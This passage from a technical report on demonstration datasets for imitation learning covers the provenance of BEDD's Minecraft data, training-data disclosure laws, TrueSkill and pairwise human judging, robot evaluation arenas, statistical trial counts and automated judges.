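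The size of the dataset is also unclear from the published reports. The report on the 2022 contest gives over 600 hours of demonstrations for the four tasks, while the BEDD paper gives 361. The BEDD team may have removed many recordings, or someone may have written hours instead of gigabytes. The file sizes support the second explanation. OpenAI's page lists about 150 gigabytes per task, or 600 in total, which is about 333 hours at BEDD's average of 1.8 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, 600 hours would need nearly 1,100 gigabytes. No source confirms the mistake, but the contest release and BEDD were probably about the same size.

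A version number would have helped here and may be needed again. OpenAI promised to upload the full action files after the contest, and the April 2025 copy of the page still included that promise. If OpenAI replaced the files without changing their names, two teams could train on different data and both call it BEDD. They could detect the difference by comparing checksums.

A permanent identifier only helps if it leads to the right files. *MineRL BASALT competition* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue entry with a DOI that describes demonstrations of four Minecraft tasks. None of BEDD's creators is listed as an author, and the one-sentence description would fit the recordings from either contest, so someone who cites the entry for BEDD may be citing something else. *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024) is a better model. It is a Zenodo backup of parts of an older Minecraft collection,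 with a version number and checksums, although it appeared five years after the original paper.

Ortega and colleagues point out that large robot collections such as Open X-Embodiment also lack robust archival indexing, so people find them mainly through papers and project pages. The data-sharing principles these researchers follow require metadata to remain available even after the data are gone. For BEDD, such metadata would at least let a reader see what an older policy was trained on.

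### Disclosure laws

Two laws in force in late 2026 require some developers of AI models or systems to publish information about their training data. Neither applies to a team that only publishes a dataset, as BEDD's did.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template covers the types and rough amounts of data, the main public datasets, the websites that supplied the most material, and any use of private, user or synthetic data.

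As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This definition includes a large language model that learned office work from screen recordings, but not a policy that only folds napkins. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on the duty only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so most teams that add a few hundred demonstrations to an existing model are exempt.

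California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers generative AI offered to the public in the state and released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data covering twelve points, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and when it was collected. The law defines generative AI by its ability to produce synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio, and it is unclear whether a robot's movements count.

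Neither law requires developers to publish the demonstrators' instructions or pay, the meaning of the actions, or the data's known faults. A company could describe a million hours of head-camera footage in a few lines, stating that it bought video containing personal information and giving the dates of filming. A tailor who wore one of the cameras could not tell from this description whether the company had footage of their work. The EU Act's rules for high-risk systems require much more detail about training data, but that documentation goes to regulators, not the public.

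### Does documentation change what users do?

There is little direct evidence on whether documentation helps people reuse or audit demonstration datasets. Karen Boyd's 2021 study, *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 participants to think aloud while they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, didn't involve demonstrations, and didn't measure whether participants went on to build better models.

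Download figures suggest that missing information does not deter many people. The LeRobot datasets whose robot is unknown had 711,729 downloads, or about 300 per dataset, compared with 54 per dataset for the SO-100, a popular, cheap robot arm. But a few well-known benchmarks may account for most of the downloads in the unknown group, and programs that fetch a dataset repeatedly can inflate the count.

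BEDD would suit a better experiment, in which researchers give two groups of engineers the cave recordings and the same training code, but give only one group the list of odd episodes. The researchers could then count how many engineers in each group remove the 67 episodes and compare how often the two groups' policies stop in a cave.

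## Judging a policy when there is no reward to score it

A program can count how often a policy stops in a cave, but people have to decide which of two houses suits a village better. BEDD therefore includes a procedure for human judges, along with 3,049 of their answers.

### How BEDD compares two agents

1. Each agent attempts the task in a fixed set of test worlds. The BEDD paper lists 11 for each task.
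2. Software picks a task at random, then picks the two agents whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty in the ranking most.
3. A judge watches the two videos side by side. Both start from the same spot in the same world, so neither agent has easier ground.
4. The judge answers factual questions about each player, such as whether it created a waterfall, and then between four and seven comparative ones, such as which player chose the better location.
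5. The judge decides which player was better overall, or calls a draw.
6. The judge gives a reason in at least 100 characters.

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate of 99% and a score of 65% on an eight-question test about Minecraft. Milani and colleagues read the judges' written reasons and removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. The remaining answers came from 65 people, and the most active of them supplied a tenth.

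The team spent $14,849 on judging, or $4.87 per usable comparison. Judges earned $3.75 per answer, and the rest presumably went on bonuses, Amazon's fees and rejected answers. Judging cost about twice as much as the labour for recording the demonstrations, estimated at $7,200, so a team that budgets only for demonstrations may be unable to evaluate the policy trained on them.

The judges' form for the waterfall task still described players taking the picture by throwing a snowball, although agents in the 2022 contest ended the episode with the Escape key. A judge who took this literally might have decided that no agent took a picture. One factual question avoids this problem because judges answer it by checking whether the video ended with the player looking at a waterfall it had built.

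### Turning verdicts into ratings

BEDD combines thousands of verdicts using TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill with a bell curve. The mean $\mu$ is the best estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the estimate's uncertainty. An agent's performance in a single video varies around its skill with standard deviation $\beta$. The better performance wins unless the two are within a small margin of each other, which counts as a draw.

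Suppose agent A beats agent B. Leaving out the draw margin, the new ratings are

$$\mu_A \leftarrow \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_B \leftarrow \mu_B - \frac{\sigma_B^2}{c}\,v(t),$$

$$\sigma_A^2 \leftarrow \sigma_A^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right],$$

and likewise for $\sigma_B^2$, where

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2, \quad t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}, \quad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \quad w(t) = v(t)\,[v(t) + t].$$

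$\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area to its left.

New agents usually start with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. For two new agents, $c = 13.2$, $t = 0$, $v = 0.80$ and $w = 0.64$. The winner gains $69.4 / 13.2 \times 0.80 \approx 4.2$ points and the loser drops by the same amount, so the ratings become 29.2 and 20.8. Both standard deviations fall to 7.2. According to these ratings, the loser still has about a one in five chance of being the better agent.

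Surprising results change the ratings more. Suppose an expert is rated 35 and a random agent 15, both with $\sigma = 2$. The expert's rating rises by 0.002 if it wins and falls by about 2 if it loses. The software therefore avoids pairs with an obvious winner.

A draw between two new agents leaves both TrueSkill means at 25 but lowers $\sigma$ to about 6.5. This is a larger drop than after a win, because a draw suggests that the two agents have similar skill. TrueSkill treats a draw the same way whether both agents built fine waterfalls or both walked in circles.

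### The 2022 results

The contest organisers normalised the ratings for each task by subtracting the average of all the agents' ratings and dividing by their standard deviation (or by 1, if that was larger). They then combined the four tasks. These are some of the scores:

| Agent | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
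| Expert 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | -0.10 | 0.56 |
| Behaviour cloning baseline | -0.32 | -0.42 | -0.19 | -0.23 | -0.43 |
| Random actions | -1.35 | -1.16 | -1.14 | -1.29 | -1.80 |

The text of the contest report gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but GoUp's four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91.

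GoUp's score is weak evidence about learning from demonstrations because the team also relied on hand-labelled images and scripts. It labelled about 26,000 images to train programs that recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. It also wrote scripts to build the pillars, walls and doors of a house, and used a cloned policy mainly for getting around. The baseline, which only cloned the demonstrations on top of OpenAI's VPT model, beat random actions on every task but scored far below the experts.

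The experts were two of the BEDD paper's authors, who knew what the judges would look for. None of the contractors who recorded the demonstrations took part, so the table doesn't show how a policy that imitated a contractor perfectly would score.

The scores also depend on which agents are in the pool, as Shah and colleagues warned after the first contest. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30. The best gets a normalised score of 1.22. If an expert with a rating of 45 joins, the same agent's score drops to 0, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The 2021 winner scored 0.67 on a leaderboard without human players, and the 2022 winner scored 0.73 on one with two experts, so the similar scores don't mean the programs were equally good. Shah and colleagues also thought a second round of judging might have reordered the top three teams of 2021.

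These results are old and do not indicate how well a current agent would play. To place a newer agent on this scale, a team has to run it in the same worlds and have people compare its videos with the published ones. BEDD includes the web page and software for this.

### What the specific questions reveal

A player can win a comparison in BEDD without doing the task well. One judge preferred a player that hadn't finished its waterfall because it could at least find its way around, while the other player had failed to climb the hillside. Another judge chose a player because it managed to build a house at all, but complained that the blocks were wrong.

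The specific questions show why an agent won or lost. GoUp made waterfalls about as often as people did, but it chose poor places and took poor pictures. On the cave task, it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was the weak point. That gives the team something to fix, which they could not have learned from a rating of 0.31 alone.

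The form told judges to choose "Draw" for the better location if neither player had made a waterfall, so a middling score for location can come from mediocre choices of location or from many pairs without a waterfall. The random agent is a useful check on the judges because it should do badly on everything except harm to the village. An agent that achieves nothing also damages very little, so a low rate of harm is impressive only in an agent that builds something.

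Judges can also watch the demonstration itself. In *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), they see a video of a person doing a task and two anonymous robot attempts to imitate it. They mark each attempt as a success, partial success or failure, rate the imitation from 0 to 10, and pick the better attempt. Averaged across four models, each fine-tuned on ten demonstrations per task, success fell from 42% when the robot's scene matched the person's to 29% when the robot had to reach the same goal with a different kind of object. The average rating fell only from 6.3 to 5.6, so an average rating around 6 can occur even when most attempts fail.

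Showing judges the demonstration makes the goal clearer than describing it in writing. But for village houses, it could lead them to favor the closest copy, even though BEDD's instructions were to deviate slightly while keeping the same style.

### Why fewer draws may not mean better agents

In the 2021 contest, judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons, according to the report on the 2022 contest. In 2022, they called a draw in 28% of comparisons for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses. The organisers collected extra answers for the last two tasks to make up for the draws. Across all four tasks, 1,914 of the 3,049 answers named a winner, at a cost of $7.76 each.

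The agents may have become easier to tell apart. In 2022, teams could start from VPT, which could already move around Minecraft, so the agents differed in what they did after reaching a place. But the organisers also replaced a small group of contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, as Milani and colleagues acknowledge. The 2022 pool also included two experts and an agent that acted at random. Comparisons with them are easy to judge, and none of the three appears on the 2021 leaderboard.

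The organisers treat a choice of winner as more informative than a draw. That is right if the judge saw a difference, but a judge who feels obliged to choose can simply guess. Showing the 2021 videos to judges recruited as they were in 2022 could separate the effect of the agents from that of the judges.

### Comparing robots in many places

A real kitchen can't be reset to exactly the same starting state, as a Minecraft world can. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches conditions only within each pair of attempts. A server assigns two policies to an evaluator without naming them. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction, runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The evaluator then scores each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains why.

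In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities made 612 pairwise comparisons between seven policies on the same type of robot arm. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on the task from each comparison, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the ranking from all the attempts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the pairwise and full rankings come from the same scenes and evaluators, while the conventional test used different ones.

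Evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because the robot moved more confidently. A team that records only success or progress loses this information, which matters most for fuzzy tasks. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticises RoboArena for giving neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The total implies 612 attempts per policy, but without the intervals it is hard to know which adjacent policies in the ranking really differ.

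*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several types of robot. In September and October 2026, operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five robot policies and three general AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of the eight succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. In 901 comparisons between a general model and a robot policy, the general model got further in 394 and the robot policy in 265.

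Their rating method deals with the problem of draws. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and estimates both from the results using

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}.$$

A policy with $\theta = 0$ succeeds 12% of the time on a task of difficulty 2 and 88% of the time on one of difficulty -2. A task's estimated difficulty rises if both policies fail and falls if both succeed. A similar model could use the answers to BEDD's factual questions, which record whether each player made a waterfall, regardless of which player won.

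In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the robot policies on 100 demonstrations of each task. Before fine-tuning, MolmoAct2 was the best of the five policies in every category, but afterward GR00T N1.7 led on one robot and π0.5 on two others. A team that plans to collect demonstrations should therefore choose its base model by comparing several after fine-tuning on a small batch, rather than by their original ranking.

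### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Trials | Margin at 30% success | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points | 31 points |
| 25 | 18 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 4 points |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs 10 trials per task, so it reports only totals across tasks and recommends at least 100 trials per task for finer comparisons. The margin-of-error formula fails for success rates near 0% and 100%. It gives a policy with 20 successes in 20 trials a margin of zero, but an exact calculation in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) shows that the true success rate could be as low as 83%.

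The margin of error is larger for the difference between two success rates than for a single rate. With 50 trials each and success around 30%, it is 18 points. Allshire and colleagues gave each design 50 trials per task. Two of the designs loaded a dish rack successfully 30.0% and 34.7% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The same two threw bottles into a bin successfully 67.3% and 38.9% of the time, a difference that is almost certainly real.

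Testing both policies from the same starting points reduces the number of trials needed. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. The standard formula gives this number if the policies' outcomes differ in about 30% of pairs, but gives 96 if they differ in half.

Choosing informative pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank policies. With active pairing, RoboColosseum needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with its final ranking, compared with roughly 1,000 with uniform sampling.

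The same reasoning applies to human preferences. Suppose a team wants to know whether filtering its demonstrations leads to better village houses, and judges would prefer the house from the policy trained on filtered demonstrations in 60% of the comparisons where they pick a winner. The team needs 194 comparisons with a winner to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. If 44% of comparisons end in a draw, it needs about 345 in total, which would cost about $1,700 at BEDD's price.

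This assumes that every comparison uses new videos. If each policy builds one house in each of BEDD's 11 test villages, there are only 11 pairs of videos, each with about 31 verdicts. These would show very precisely which houses people prefer in those villages, but not how the policies build elsewhere, so adding villages would help more than adding judges. The team also needs several training runs for each version of the data, because one lucky run can be mistaken for an effect of filtering.

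People who test robots often check the results as they go and stop when the difference looks convincing. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows repeated checks and needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which suit tasks where an attempt can be partly right.

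### Cheaper measures

During development, a team may want to compare hundreds of versions of a policy, too many for people to judge. Allshire and colleagues checked three measures that require no robot: the training loss, the same loss on held-out demonstrations (the validation loss), and the distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's on held-out data (the action error). Policies with a lower training loss or action error tended to do better on the real robot. The validation loss had no significant relationship with success. In one training run it began to rise while the robot was still improving, so the common practice of stopping when validation loss is lowest would have produced a worse policy.

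Training loss is only useful for comparing policies trained on the same data. A filter that removes unusual houses makes the remaining actions easier to predict, so the loss falls even if the new policy builds worse houses. Action error has a similar weakness on fuzzy tasks. If the demonstrator puts the door on the left and the policy puts it on the right, the error is large, although both houses may be equally good.

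Simulation is closer to a real test. Over 12 saved versions of their policies, Allshire and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real success, and 0.91 for partial progress. With so few versions, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.96. Several versions also came from the same training run, so they are not fully independent. Simulation helps with folding or stacking, where the hard part is running the robot. It helps less with BASALT, which already runs in a simulated world and still needs someone to judge the results.

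BEDD includes a task with a clear reward, obtaining a diamond shovel, so that teams can test their training programs quickly. This task can reveal a broken program, but it doesn't test matters of taste. Milani and colleagues also suggest tracking how long an agent takes and how many blocks it places. They warn against training on these numbers, because an agent could place 180 blocks and make only a heap.

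The tone of the written reasons was a poor substitute for the ratings. A sentiment classifier labelled 92% of the reasons positive in comparisons involving an expert, 65% in those involving the cloning baseline and 63% in those involving the random agent. The baseline and the random agent did not differ significantly in tone, although their ratings were far apart.

### Reward models and AI judges

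Automatic scoring of the videos could replace some of the human comparisons. Tian and colleagues tested the three reward models described earlier on recordings from RoboArena. They added up each model's rewards over each attempt and checked how often the attempt with the higher total was also the one the human evaluator had scored higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Type of task | Pairs ranked as people did |
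|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 72–77% |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

One of the three relies on GPT-5, so using a capable general model did not solve the problem at that time. Adding up rewards may also favour slow attempts, because a longer video has more rewards to add.

Suppose again that people would prefer the filtered policy's house in 60% of verdicts. An automatic judge that agrees with people 75% of the time, and otherwise errs at random, would prefer it in

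$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 55\%$$

of pairs. Detecting this takes about 780 comparisons instead of 194. If the judge agrees with people only 57% of the time, the share is 51.4% and the number needed is about 10,000. Automatic comparisons are cheap, so even this might be affordable. But the errors are not random, because these models tend to reward failures that look like progress. More comparisons would then make the team more confident in the wrong policy.

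GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models probably judge better. But in autumn 2026, RoboColosseum, which tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, still relied on up to 30 full-time human operators to run and assess the robots. It used a language model for the easier job of sorting tasks into categories, as Atreya and colleagues had done in 2025 with about 95% accuracy. They also had a model write a report on each policy's strengths, with every claim linked to the supporting videos so that people could check it.

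BEDD's 1,914 decisive verdicts are a ready-made test for an AI judge. A team can show a model both videos and the human judges' form, swap left and right to see whether its answer changes, and compare its choices with people's. The team should leave out pairs that include an expert or the random agent, because a high score on those would show only that the model can detect obvious differences. It should also report accuracy separately for each question, since a model that reliably detects damage to a village may still be unable to tell which house looks better.

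### What to report with a score

A score means little without some facts about the training data and the judges:

| Fact | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What the policy learned from besides the demonstrations | GoUp also used hand-labelled images and scripts, so its score doesn't measure what the recordings taught it. |
| Where people recorded the demonstrations | RoboColosseum's operators recorded theirs at the test sites with the same robots. π0.5 then succeeded 84% of the time on one type of arm, which doesn't show that it would do so elsewhere. |
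| Who the judges were and what they read | Experienced builders may prefer different houses from casual players, and the snowball in BEDD's form could have changed answers about pictures. |
| Whether they knew which policy was which | A judge who knows which policy is new may favour it. |
| How many answers the team removed, and why | Removing 12% for irrelevant text is reasonable, but removing answers that disagree with the majority would hide differences in taste. |
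| How many starting points and training runs there were | A thousand verdicts on 11 pairs of videos are still about 11 pairs of videos. |
| Which other agents were in the pool | A normalised rating changes when the pool does. |
| How draws and stopped attempts count | One policy in RoboColosseum has a success rate of 0% on a drawer task after a single attempt. The team stopped for safety and counted the other 24 planned attempts as failures. |

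For the filtering experiment, a team could report that it trained three policies on all the demonstrations and three on the filtered ones, and ran them in 345 new villages. It would add that Minecraft players compared one pair of houses from each village without knowing which policy built which, and that they preferred the filtered policies' house in 116 pairs, preferred the other house in 78, and called 151 draws. The team should also publish the videos so readers can see whether the preferred houses are good or only better than the ones they were compared with.
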